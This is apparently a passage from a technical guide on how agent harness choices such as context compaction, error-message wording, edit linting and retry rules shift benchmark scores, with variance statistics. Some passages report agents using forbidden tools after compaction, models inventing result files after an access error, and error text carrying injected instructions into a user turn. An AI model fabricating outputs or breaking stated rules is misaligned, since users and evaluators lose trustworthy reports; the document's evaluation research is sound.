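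The conclusion holds less well for harder sessions, which included tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 4.0. In those sessions, GPT-6.1 Sol scored about 25% higher in CTXAgent and in OpenCode than in Codex. Compaction may not have caused the gap, because these harnesses differ in much more than their context policies.

### What production harnesses do

Among the harnesses whose code Rombaut compared, Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI and OpenCode all have a language model write a summary when the history reaches a token limit, but the details differ:

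- Aider gives the job to a cheaper "weak model", so a second model influences the result.
- Gemini CLI adds a turn in which the model checks whether the summary has lost anything important.
- Codex CLI treats compaction between user messages differently from compaction in the middle of a task, when it puts the initial context back above the last user message.
- Cline lets the model request a summary but can also trigger one itself.

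Even the source code of a named harness is a reliable guide to only one version and configuration. In the OpenCode source that Rombaut read, the harness first replaces tool outputs older than the latest 40,000 tokens and then summarizes. Busch and colleagues report that the replacement step is optional and off by default in version 1.19.3.

Rombaut did not have access to Claude Code's source. According to Busch and colleagues, Claude Code trims old tool results, moves large ones out of the context and summarizes when the context nears its limit. Claude Opus 5.5 never reached that limit in their three sessions with the default window, but Claude Code summarized once per session when the window was 200,000 tokens. Two evaluations could therefore both name this version of Claude Code but differ in whether the model ever worked from a summary.

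### Compaction on the provider's servers

For models hosted by OpenAI, Codex CLI sends the history to a compaction service on OpenAI's servers to be shortened. The evaluator can see when this happens, but may not know which model shortened the history or what instructions it was given. OpenAI can also change the service while the harness version stays the same.

An evaluator can at least detect when compaction happens. Busch and colleagues routed every request through a logging program and counted a compaction when the prompt shrank by more than 25% and by more than 10,000 tokens between two requests. They list Codex's compaction threshold as 13,000 tokens below the context window, which would be 187,000 for a 200,000-token window, but their log showed compaction at about 145,000. The cause of the difference is unclear, so evaluators can't rely on a documented threshold without measuring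 it.

If the harness sends the full history and the provider then shortens it, the harness's log will not show the change. The input token count the provider reports for each request may still reveal it. Where the provider allows it, the evaluator can turn off automatic compaction and use a policy in the harness instead, so that the log can capture its text.

### Which tasks are most exposed

A policy for what stays in the context has no effect until a run is long enough to trigger it. The longest runs in these studies come from KernelBench, a benchmark in which the agent keeps improving a program for graphics processors. When Nguyen and colleagues tested Kimi K2.7 without compaction, 98% of runs filled the 256,000-token context window before finishing their 200 steps. The resulting programs ran 1.30 times as fast as the baseline, compared with 2.23 times with CliffCompaction.

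Removing earlier content from the context should do more harm in tasks where the agent cannot obtain the evidence again than in coding tasks, where the files remain on disk. Such evidence includes a message that a system displays once, a measurement that changes, or a fact the user mentioned at the start. Lindenbauer and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to tasks with short observations, where masking saves less.

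Rules stated early in a run need particular attention in safety evaluations because compaction can remove them. Busch and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhiqi Wang and others in which side constraints survived compaction only about 17% of the time, and one by Shiyang Chen in which agents used forbidden tools more often after compaction. In Busch and colleagues' own sessions, which were easier, nearly every model followed the rules in over 99% of replies. An agent that breaks a rule after compaction may no longer have had the rule in its context, so the evaluator needs to check the exact request sent on that turn before blaming the model.

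### Parameters to fix

- **The trigger:** its unit and value. A limit of 85% falls at 170,000 tokens for a model with a window of 200,000 and at 850,000 for one with a million, so a comparison of models needs an absolute number of tokens or turns.
- **What stays in full:** the number of recent turns or tokens, and whether the instructions, the task and later user messages are always included.
- **The replacement text:** the exact wording of placeholders, including any advice on how to recover the missing text.
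- **The summarizer:** its model version, prompt and temperature, and whether it reads the original observations or masked ones. If each model summarizes its own history, the score partly reflects how well it writes summaries.
- **Retrieval:** which tools return removed text, and whether the prompt mentions them only when they exist.
- **Cache settings:** any option, such as SWE-agent's polling, that delays changes to the history.
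- **Limits on the run:** turns, tokens and money, because some policies make runs longer.

The log should record every compaction with its turn number. If no run included a compaction, the compaction policy cannot explain a difference in scores, although the unused tools and instructions that come with it still might.

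## Writing error messages, checks on edits and other feedback

After a failed tool call, the model has to decide whether to repeat the call, change it, or stop and report the problem. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, sort tool errors by which decision is right:

| Kind of error | Example | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | A server is briefly unavailable (HTTP 503) | Repeat the same call |
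| Fixable | An edit fails because the old text is empty | Change the argument and call again |
| Unrecoverable | A service requires a token that the agent lacks (HTTP 403) | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A file is missing, or a command exits with an error code | Depends on the context |

The wording of an error message, its place in the conversation and the harness's rules all affect whether a model keeps trying after an error. A model that gives up on a briefly unavailable server fails a task it might have finished, and one that keeps calling a forbidden service uses up its turns.

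### One failed edit with four different messages

Take the date-parser edit that a strict tool rejects because `parts = text.split("/")` occurs twice. The harness could report this in any of these invented forms:

```text
Bare code            Error 422

Raw error            ValueError: old text is not unique in src/dates.py

Value to change      "old" matches lines 2 and 6 of src/dates.py.
                     Include neighbouring lines so that it matches only once.

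Alternatives         "old" matches two places. Call again with one of:
                     occurrence=1   (line 2, in parse_us)
                     occurrence=2   (line 6, in parse_german)
```

The bare code doesn't show whether repeating the call would help. The raw error gives the cause, but the model has to work out the fix. The third message gives the change to make, and with the last one the model only has to pick from a list.

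*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) measured how much such details help in 50 small text games. The model submitted a plan of up to four commands, such as "go east", and the harness ran it from the start of the game. If a command was invalid, the harness returned feedback and the model wrote a new plan, with at most four attempts per game. The table shows how many games each model won.

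| Feedback on an invalid command | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 14 | 8 |
| Position and text of the rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| The same and up to 12 valid commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same and up to 12 valid commands, in JSON | 36 | 29 |

Most of the gain came from the list of valid commands, and whether the harness wrote it in prose or JSON made little difference. With the original error message, raising the limit from four attempts to eight led to no additional wins on a subset of 15 games.

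The experiment is weaker evidence about the value of locating an error. The original message already gave the number of the faulty command, and every retry included the rejected plan, so the second row added almost nothing. The list also gave the models the game's exact wording. In one game, the model planned to "take spork", but the game required "take spork from type 4 chest", which was on the list.

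A coding tool can rarely list every valid next step. In such cases, Ray and Goyal advise reporting only what the validator can determine. A raw error may be enough. Woo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ioannis Prokopiou and others in which agents that wrote database queries recovered about as well when given raw database errors as when given feedback based on the database's schema.

### SWE-agent's check on edits

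SWE-agent's guardrail runs a linter, a program that looks for mistakes in code, on every edit. If an edit introduces a serious error, such as a missing bracket or wrong indentation, the harness discards the edit. It then sends the model the error, the surrounding lines with and without the edit, and a request to try again.

Yang and colleagues added the check because agents tended to break a file and then edit the same passage repeatedly. GPT-4 Turbo often triggered it, with at least one failed edit in 1,185 of 2,294 runs (51.7%) on the full SWE-bench. An edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually being accepted, but only 57.2% if the first attempt failed. These percentages don't measure whether the task was solved. If the 90.5% counts from the first attempt, the two figures imply that about 78% of edits passed on the first attempt.

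The drop to 57.2% doesn't show that one failure causes the next, because difficult edits are more likely to fail the first time and would also be more likely to fail again. Even with the check on, a series of failed edits accounted for 23.4% of 248 failed runs on SWE-bench Lite, according to a language model that classified the runs.

The check also blocks edits that break the code only temporarily. Suppose an agent tries to disable a long block of Python by adding triple quotation marks above and below it in two separate edits. After the first edit the file no longer parses, so the guardrail rejects it, and the agent has to replace the whole block at once. A linter for current Python may also reject valid code in an old project, or a deliberately faulty file that a test requires. If the linter rejects an edit whenever the file contains any error, rather than only when the edit adds one,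 an agent can't fix two errors one at a time.

SWE-agent's three-point drop without the check was measured with a 2023 model. Current models do well in mini-SWE-agent, which has no such check, but they might do better with one.

To test whether the model benefits from the linter's error message or from having faulty edits blocked, an evaluator can run it with three versions of the edit tool: one that rejects faulty edits, one that applies them and returns the linter's error as a warning, and one without a linter. If the model does as well with warnings as with rejection, it benefits from the information, and blocking the edits is unnecessary.

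### Identical guidance in different places

Woo and colleagues held the text of the feedback constant and changed where it appeared. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using five forms of delivery:

| Form | What the model sees | Failed call stays in the history |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The error in the tool result | Yes |
| C1 | The error in the tool result, followed by a sentence of guidance | Yes |
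| C2 | A note with the error and guidance, normally at the end of the user's earlier message | No |
| C3 | The same note in a new user turn after the failure | Yes |
| C4 | The same note in a new user turn | No |

For a transient error, the guidance reads: "This is a temporary failure. Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." Since the guidance gives the right decision, the experiment measures whether models act on it, not whether they can diagnose an error themselves.

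When the tool result contained the plain error, five of the first six models retried the call after at most 37% of transient errors. When the harness removed the failed call and moved the error into a note, these five nearly always handled transient and fixable errors correctly, even without guidance. But two models stopped less often after unrecoverable errors when the note included no guidance.

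Llama models had a more serious problem with C2. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after an unrecoverable error in 95% of cases with C0, 2% with C2 and 100% with C3. Stronger wording did not help the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which called a tool again in all 60 trials despite the instruction "Do not call any tool again". It stopped in 59 of 60 trials when the harness put a new user message after the failed exchange. An evaluator whose harness deletes failed calls to keep the history short could easily conclude that Llama models persist with forbidden actions.

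Most other models did about equally well with C2 and C3. C3 was ahead by 3.9 points among the smaller models and 5.3 among the larger ones, but the difference disappears without the two Llama models, and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with C3. The evidence against plain C0 is stronger. Woo and colleagues inserted errors at 30 places in real coding sessions and tested one model from each size group. With C3, the models chose correctly in 56% and 58% of cases, about 34 percentage points more than with C0. All 30 places came from six sessions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

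No single rule on whether to keep a record of a failed call suits every case. Woo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Esmail Gumaan of models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, in which a record of the failed call raised the probability that the model would repeat it from 6% to 54%. But models repeated the call most often when they restarted from a history without the failure.

### From a better decision to a finished task

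Woo and colleagues then built C3 into software that serves models, with fixed rules that recognise errors from their text. They tested it on ToolMaze, a benchmark that deliberately makes tools fail. On explicit errors, the pass rate rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. Qwen3-8B gained most on transient errors, where its pass rate rose from 3% to 43%. For permanent errors, a pass means only that the model stopped, since it could not complete the task.

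The rules recognised too few errors to show the full effect. They attached the right guidance to 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong guidance to 3.9% and none to the rest. A client program with access to the type of every inserted error scored another 16.8 and 18.5 points higher. It did so even though it put its guidance in the tool result, which was the weaker position in most of the earlier comparisons, so identifying the error seems to matter more than where the message appears.

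On a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet, the same software had no measurable effect (−1.1 and +0.5 points). The benchmark's 24 tasks run over several turns, and the score depends on the final state. Woo and colleagues suggest that one better decision may not change the outcome of such a task. The rules also gave no guidance when a tool was missing, because they classed that error as ambiguous.

A small test with a coding agent is more worrying for honesty evaluations. The agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access, then write a result file. With C3, two Qwen3 models reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, Qwen3-8B wrote a result file in two of six runs and Qwen3-32B in three of six. Neither had any data, so they must have invented the contents. Twelve runs per condition are few, but they suggest that the wording and placement of an access error can change how often a model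 appears to fabricate results.

C3 also has a security drawback. It copies the tool's error text into a user turn, which models generally treat as more authoritative than tool output. An attacker who controls the error text can therefore get instructions into a user turn. If an evaluation of resistance to such attacks uses C3, it should also include a version that leaves the error in the tool result.

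### Failures that look like success

A tool can also return a wrong result in the normal format, such as a negative price or an old error page saved as content. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, built a program that checks results against simple rules, such as that prices are positive or that an order's status comes from a known set. It learns most of these rules from ordinary runs on other tasks. When a result breaks a rule, the program leaves the result unchanged and attaches a receipt that lists the violated rule and tools that might help the agent recover.

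On 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent failures, receipts raised the completion rate of four models from 10.9% (35 of 320 runs) to 28.1% (90 of 320). In simulated customer service for a shop, two models gained 14 and 12 points. In separate tests on ToolMaze, the gain disappeared when the receipt didn't list recovery tools. When it did list them, a general caution worked as well as an exact description of the fault. As in Ray and Goyal's result, a model that detects a problem may still need to be shown what it can do about it.

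Receipts don't help everywhere. They had no net effect in a held-out test on tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The checker also flagged 1.39% of correct ToolMaze results as faulty. If such errors are independent, a run with 20 correct results has about a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm. Some agents did worse with receipts in fault-free runs. The checker's detection rate fell to 46% for kinds of fault its learned rules didn't cover.

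Ordinary success messages can mislead too. When a command produces no output, SWE-agent reports that it ran, but the command may not have done what the task required. *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) describes an agent that had to turn a chair to face a table in Blender, a 3D graphics program. The agent rotated the chair by 180 degrees and received a success message, but the chair was still 90 degrees off. When the agent could read the chair's orientation first, it chose the right rotation and checked the saved scene.

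Wu and colleagues measured how much such reading matters across eight desktop applications. Their system generates simple commands for an application, some that change a document and others that only read it. They ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on 368 tasks with all the commands, then told it not to use the read-only ones. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Application | Tasks | Reading allowed | Reading forbidden | Change in points |
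|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 76 | 63.2% | 32.9% | −30.3 |
| Writer (text) | 56 | 89.3% | 69.6% | −19.7 |
| Blender (3D graphics) | 35 | 45.7% | 31.4% | −14.3 |
| FreeCAD (technical design) | 31 | 77.4% | 71.0% | −6.4 |
| QGIS (maps) | 54 | 77.8% | 72.2% | −5.6 |
| GIMP, Impress and Inkscape | 116 | | | 0.0 in each |
| All | 368 | 72.3% | 60.3% | −12.0 |

By these percentages, the agent solved 44 fewer tasks without reading commands, and 34 of those were in Calc and Writer. A check of the logs confirmed that it obeyed the ban. An agent may need to read a spreadsheet to choose its edit as well as to check the result, and the experiment can't separate these two uses. It also covers only one model, and single attempts might give a different gap.

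An agent can check a result and still miss a mistake. In a separate audit, Wu and colleagues found 581 runs in which the agent reported success but the saved file was wrong. In 416 of them, the agent had read the file or its contents back independently. Some applications also let an agent set a property that it cannot easily read. QGIS has a direct command for setting a symbol's angle but none for reading it, so the agent has to search the symbol's separate layers.

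### Rules that end a run or hide a failure

Some harnesses end the run when a tool call fails, so the model cannot recover. Li and colleagues built Toolathlon on an early version of OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. By default, the SDK ended the run if the model called a tool that did not exist or if a call returned an error. They changed this so that the harness returns the error to the model as an observation and the run continues.

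They did not publish scores under the old rule, but a rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 20 tool-calling turns per task. If each turn makes one call and each call has an independent 2% chance of failing, a harness that stops at the first error would end about a third of 20-turn runs early ($1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$).

Toolathlon's results suggest that many of those runs could have recovered. Every model had some errors during tool execution, but Li and colleagues found no significant link between a model's rate of these errors and its overall success rate. They suggest that error messages may even help a model learn how a tool works. For a given model, runs with errors usually succeeded less often than runs without them, especially for GPT-5, though harder tasks probably also cause more errors.

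Toolathlon still ends a run when the model replies without a tool call, and its prompt includes a warning about this. Under such a rule, a small formatting error can make the parser miss a tool call, so that the reply counts as a final answer. The log should therefore record whether each run ended with a deliberate submission, a reply without a call or a call that the parser could not read.

The serving software can also end runs. In Woo and colleagues' tests on Loud/Quiet, three widely used serving programs each ended at least 120 runs with errors, all of them runs of Llama-3.1-8B. One program could not parse the model's calls, and the other two rejected its conversation history. The model scored between 0.34 and 0.41 for reaching the correct final state with these programs, and at least 0.81 with the researchers' own.

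Automatic retries can hide tool failures from the model. Woo and colleagues mention a plug-in for Google's Agent Development Kit that retries a failed tool up to three times, with guidance for the model. Other harnesses can repeat a call without involving the model, so it never sees a brief outage. Such retries are sensible when outages are an accident of the test environment, but in a benchmark about recovery they remove what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, score whether a model can tell a temporary fault from a permission error that no retry will fix.

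A retry can also do damage. If a request to pay for an order times out, the payment may already have gone through, and a second request may charge the customer twice. Woo and colleagues therefore recommend retry guidance only in these cases:

- The call only reads data.
- Repeating the call has no further effect.
- The system that runs the call detects duplicates.

Before retrying any other call, the agent or harness should check whether the original attempt took effect. An evaluator should apply the same retry rule to every model and log every attempt, including those not shown to the model.

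### When feedback becomes a hint

Useful feedback makes a task easier, but with too much help the score no longer measures the intended ability. The best way to judge whether a message helps too much is to check where its information comes from. The message about the two matching lines in `src/dates.py` uses only the file and the model's own call, so any real editor could produce it. A message that recommended line 6 because the reference solution changes it would give away part of the answer.

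Panthi and Abdelfattah set rules to prevent such leaks. Their checker is not allowed to read the task's solution, the label of the inserted fault, the evaluator or a hidden route to recovery. It takes recovery tools from public descriptions and lists only those the agent already has. They also count how often a receipt leaves at least two possible actions, because a list with one entry is effectively an instruction. They acknowledge that passing this test isn't enough, since one of two options may be obviously useless.

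By the same standard, Woo and colleagues' client is only an upper bound, because no one could deploy a harness that knew the kind of every inserted error. A syntax check meets the standard because any programmer can run a linter, but running the hidden tests after each edit would not. In a small programming experiment by Ray and Goyal, the harness could return the result of one visible test and used the full test suite only for scoring. All 15 first answers passed the visible test, so the model never got feedback, even on the one answer that failed the full suite.

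Information from a legitimate source can still change what a task measures. The list of valid commands in the text games came from the game itself, but a model given the list no longer needs to know or discover the game's wording. This is a problem if the task is meant to test exploration, though not if it is meant to test planning. Similarly, an access error that includes an instruction to stop and tell the user is reasonable in a product, but an evaluation of whether models admit failure unprompted would then test instruction following instead.

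A simple baseline can show how much a list of alternatives in an error message helps the model. The evaluator replaces the model's choice after each error with a random pick from the list and counts how many tasks still succeed. If random picks do nearly as well as the model's own, the model's recovery from errors is mostly due to the list.

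## Measuring how much a score depends on the interface

Interface effects vary so much between models and tasks that an evaluator can't take the size of an effect from someone else's study. The evaluator has to measure it on their own agent and tasks:

1. Choose a few interface variants that a competent developer might have used.
2. Check that every variant allows the same actions.
3. Run the same tasks under each variant, several times.
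4. Change one component at a time, so that a difference has only one possible cause.
5. Repeat the comparison with every model of interest and see whether the ranking changes.

### Choosing and checking the variants

The variants should be interfaces that could easily have been the default. For the agent that fixes the date parser, they might include a 300-line file viewer instead of a 100-line one, or patch edits instead of string replacement. Nobody would choose meaningless tool names, so testing them would show how far the score can fall but little about how different a published score might have been. Rombaut's comparison of 13 coding agents is a good source of realistic options. He also suggests pairs that differ in one respect, such as identical tools with different control loops.

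An evaluator can check that a variant allows the same actions by running each task's reference solution through it, as Liu and colleagues did with their schemas. To compare two edit tools, the evaluator would write the reference patches as calls to each tool and compare the resulting files. This would show, for example, if one tool cannot create a new file. If a variant cuts or hides text, the evaluator should also check that the agent can retrieve it.

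A variant can pass this check and still do some of the model's work. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, describe an extreme case from their own benchmark, in which an agent collects records from a simulated data service that produces errors and duplicates. The original harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Seven models, run five times each, all submitted the same, fully correct data. When the models had to do these jobs themselves, four still scored 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored zero, partly because they had trouble writing out all the records. Both harnesses offered the same three tools, but a list of which decisions the harness makes and which it leaves to the model would have revealed the difference.

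### Changing one component at a time

The error-message experiment by Woo and colleagues, which delivered identical guidance in different ways, is a good example of a controlled change. They fixed their plans before collecting data and used serving software that always gives the same output for the same input. They could therefore compare two ways of delivering an error from exactly the same history, so any difference in the model's next action came from the delivery. However, this method doesn't cover the random sampling most agents use.

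A single setting can change several components. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, comes with four agent strategies, which evaluators select with one option. According to Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, the tool-calling strategy keeps only the first of several parallel calls and ends the run if a call is malformed, while the ReAct strategy tolerates the same error. A score gap between these two strategies could come from the prompt, the call format or the error handling.

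Testing one change at a time can miss interactions between components that depend on each other, as SWE-agent's edit command and file viewer do. After these tests, it is worth running one that combines the two changes with the largest effects.

### Comparing two variants on the same tasks

Suppose a model attempts 300 tasks once with interface A and once with interface B. The counts are invented:

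| | Solved with B | Not solved with B |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved with A** | 126 | 24 |
| **Not solved with A** | 15 | 135 |

The model solves 150 tasks (50.0%) with A and 141 (47.0%) with B. The 261 tasks with the same result under both interfaces cancel out, so the difference depends only on the other 39. If $b$ is the number of tasks solved only with A, $c$ the number solved only with B, and $n$ the number of tasks, the difference and its standard error are:

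$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b=24$, $c=15$ and $n=300$, the difference is 3.0 points and the standard error is 2.1 points. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, runs from −1.1 to 7.1 points. If the interfaces were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 15 would occur about one time in five. One run with each interface therefore can't show which is better.

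An evaluator with only the two totals would have to treat the runs as independent samples, which would double the width of the interval to about 8 points on either side of the difference. Evaluators should therefore save the result of every task. At the same rate of disagreement, they would need about 1,100 tasks, compared with the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points.

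Listing the tasks behind the difference also helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, with a single task contributing an advantage of 0.300. A lead like that may disappear when the agent attempts the task again.

### How much scores vary when nothing changes

Two runs of the same agent also disagree on some tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on SWE-bench Verified with three open-weight models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, which gave 60,000 trajectories. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

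That gap is the difference between the best and worst of ten runs, so it overstates the noise in an ordinary comparison. The standard deviation, which was mostly between 1.0 and 1.8 points, is more useful for planning. If it is 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so a lead of two or three points could easily be chance.

Runs still varied at temperature zero. Rounding and the way a server groups requests can change a token, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. Temperature also affected the average score of some models. In the harness nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at its recommended temperature (63.5%) and at zero (63.8%).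 For a model like DeepSWE-preview, a change in default temperature, such as the one in mini-SWE-agent, could affect the score more than most interface changes.

Totals can hide most of this variation. Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, and it scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points. But it solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once in six attempts. Their figures for one and two attempts imply that two runs would differ on about 36 tasks on average, almost as many as the 39 in the invented comparison of two interfaces. If tasks vary independently, that many differences should produce a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the six totals were probably closer together than usual. SWE-agent's three-point drop without its syntax check may therefore be due to chance.

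An evaluator can measure this noise by running one interface twice before comparing it with another. If those two runs disagree on as many tasks as runs with different interfaces do, most of the disagreement between the interfaces is noise.

### How many repeats

If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $d$ the true difference that the evaluator wants to detect, the number of runs per variant for an 80% chance of detecting it is about:

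$$k \approx 2\left(\frac{2.8\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

With $s = 1.5$ points, detecting a three-point difference takes 4 runs of the whole benchmark per variant. Detecting a two-point difference takes 9 runs, and a one-point difference takes 36, which few evaluators can manage.

This formula applies to a difference on the tasks in the benchmark. Whether the difference would hold on other tasks of the same kind is a broader claim, and its uncertainty also includes the choice of tasks. For that, the evaluator calculates $d_i$, the success rate with A minus the success rate with B, for each task $i$ and uses the spread of these values:

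$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}{n(n-1)}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average of the $d_i$. With one run per interface, this gives almost exactly the earlier formula. Repeated runs make each $d_i$ more accurate but do not add tasks, so counting five runs of 300 tasks as 1,500 independent results would make the interval too narrow.

A bootstrap can calculate the interval for more complicated designs. The program draws tasks at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, recalculates the result, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each time the program draws a task, it must include all of that task's runs, under every interface and model.

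Testing many variants also makes false positives more likely. With ten variants that have no effect, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero is about 40% if the tests are independent. The highest score is probably partly due to luck, so the evaluator should rerun that variant before reporting how much it helps.

### Crossing models with interfaces

Running one model with several variants of the interface shows whether that model's score depends on the interface. To learn whether a ranking of models depends on it, the evaluator has to run every model with every variant.

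Bjarnason and colleagues report that Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks in the nano-agent harness and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% in nano-agent and 34.4% in R2E-Gym, where its developers had trained it. Devstral-2 therefore leads by 32.1 points in nano-agent and by 0.5 in R2E-Gym. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of the harness depends on the model. Its size is the difference between the two leads, 31.6 points. This figure combines four noisy scores instead of two, so detecting an interaction takes about twice as many runs per score as detecting an equally large difference between two interfaces.

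*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), the largest of the crossed studies, combined open-weight models with four complete harnesses and ran every task four times. Three of the models ran on all six benchmarks, for a total of 72 configurations and 35,472 scheduled attempts. The table shows the average percentage of tasks that four models solved on SWE-bench-45, a selection of 45 SWE-bench tasks.

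| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 |

Codex CLI is the best harness for DeepSeek and Qwen and the worst for MiniMax and Kimi. The ranking of models also changes with the harness. MiniMax leads DeepSeek by 31 points in OpenCode but trails it by 5.5 in Codex CLI. The 5.5-point deficit is only 10 of 180 attempts, so it could be chance, but the loss of the 31-point lead is very unlikely to be. The reversal between Kimi and Qwen is more convincing because Kimi leads by 27 points in OpenCode and trails by 16 in Codex CLI.

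In a larger table, the interaction for each pairing is the difference between its score and the score that the averages predict:

$$\Delta_{m,h} = s_{m,h} - \bar s_m - \bar s_h + \bar s$$

Here $s_{m,h}$ is the score of model $m$ in harness $h$, $\bar s_m$ and $\bar s_h$ are the averages for that model and that harness, and $\bar s$ is the average of the whole table. Kimi averages 29.3, Codex CLI averages 26.0 and the whole table averages 32.4, so Kimi should score about 22.9 in Codex CLI. It scores 10.6, 12 points less.

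Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use the same formula to predict the share of runs that end normally and produce output the grader can read. On this benchmark, Kimi's share in Codex CLI is also well below the prediction, so aborted or ungradable runs may account for part of its low score. Such runs do not explain its low score on ClawMark, a benchmark of office work over several simulated days. Every Kimi run in Codex CLI ended properly there, but the average score was only 12.0, compared with 70.4 in OpenCode.

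Because the study compares complete harnesses, it can't show which component causes these differences.

In the smaller study, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models with all four τ-bench strategies on the same 15 shop tasks, with one attempt per task for each combination. The results can settle little because there were so few tasks.

| Strategy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
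|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o ties with Sonnet under one strategy and comes last under another. Its score varies by 0.267 across strategies, a difference of only four tasks. It did better with tool-calling on six tasks and with ReAct on two, and the paired formula gives an interval of −8 to 61 points for the difference. When the researchers repeated Sonnet's tool-calling run with the same settings, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. ReAct came last with all three models, which is some evidence that it is worse here, but the changes in the models' ranking could easily be noise.

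### Whether rankings carry over to another harness

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well two harnesses agree on model rankings. It uses about 30,000 runs from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests many models in more than one harness. On the paper's scale, 1 means two randomly chosen harnesses would rank the models identically, and 0 means knowing one ranking would not help predict the other.

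Agreement was highest, at 0.852 (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947), on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. It was lowest, at 0.151 (0.004 to 0.577), on Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks. The intervals are wide because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses and many combinations of model and harness were missing. Even so, the results show that agreement on one benchmark doesn't guarantee agreement on another.

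More tasks do not solve this problem. In their model, the reliability of a ranking of models, with $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ harnesses, is:

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance due to lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ is the variance from models suiting particular tasks, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance from models suiting particular harnesses, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks the $\sigma_{IM}^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ terms of the denominator towards zero but leaves the $\sigma_{MA}^2$ term the same. Adding another harness would reduce that term. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153.

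In the same data, rankings of fixed combinations of model and harness were very reliable (0.935 or above on every benchmark). A leaderboard can therefore rank these combinations reliably but still be a poor guide to how the models themselves compare.

### Do models matter more than harnesses?

The crossed studies do not support a general rule about whether the model or the harness affects scores more. Readers of leaderboards often assume that the model determines most of the score and the harness adds a few points, while some papers, including *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, claim that the harness often matters more.

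Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran all four models on four of the benchmarks. For each of these, the table divides the variance among their 16 published scores into parts due to the model, the harness and the pairing of the two. The pairing part also includes run-to-run noise.

| Benchmark | Model | Harness | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-45 | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 58% | 13% | 29% |
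| VitaBench (services with simulated users) | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| LOCA-Bench (planning with long contexts) | 9% | 67% | 23% |

The harness's effect on scores differs by benchmark. On LOCA-Bench, every model scored far higher in Codex CLI than in any other harness. MiniMax, for example, scored 87.0% in Codex CLI and at most 24.0% in the others. On VitaBench, the harness hardly affected scores, and nearly every run ended properly.

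These shares also depend on which models are compared. Qwen scored well below the others on VitaBench, and excluding it lowers the model's share from 86% to 43%. Harnesses will therefore look more important in a study of closely matched models than in one that includes a weak model.

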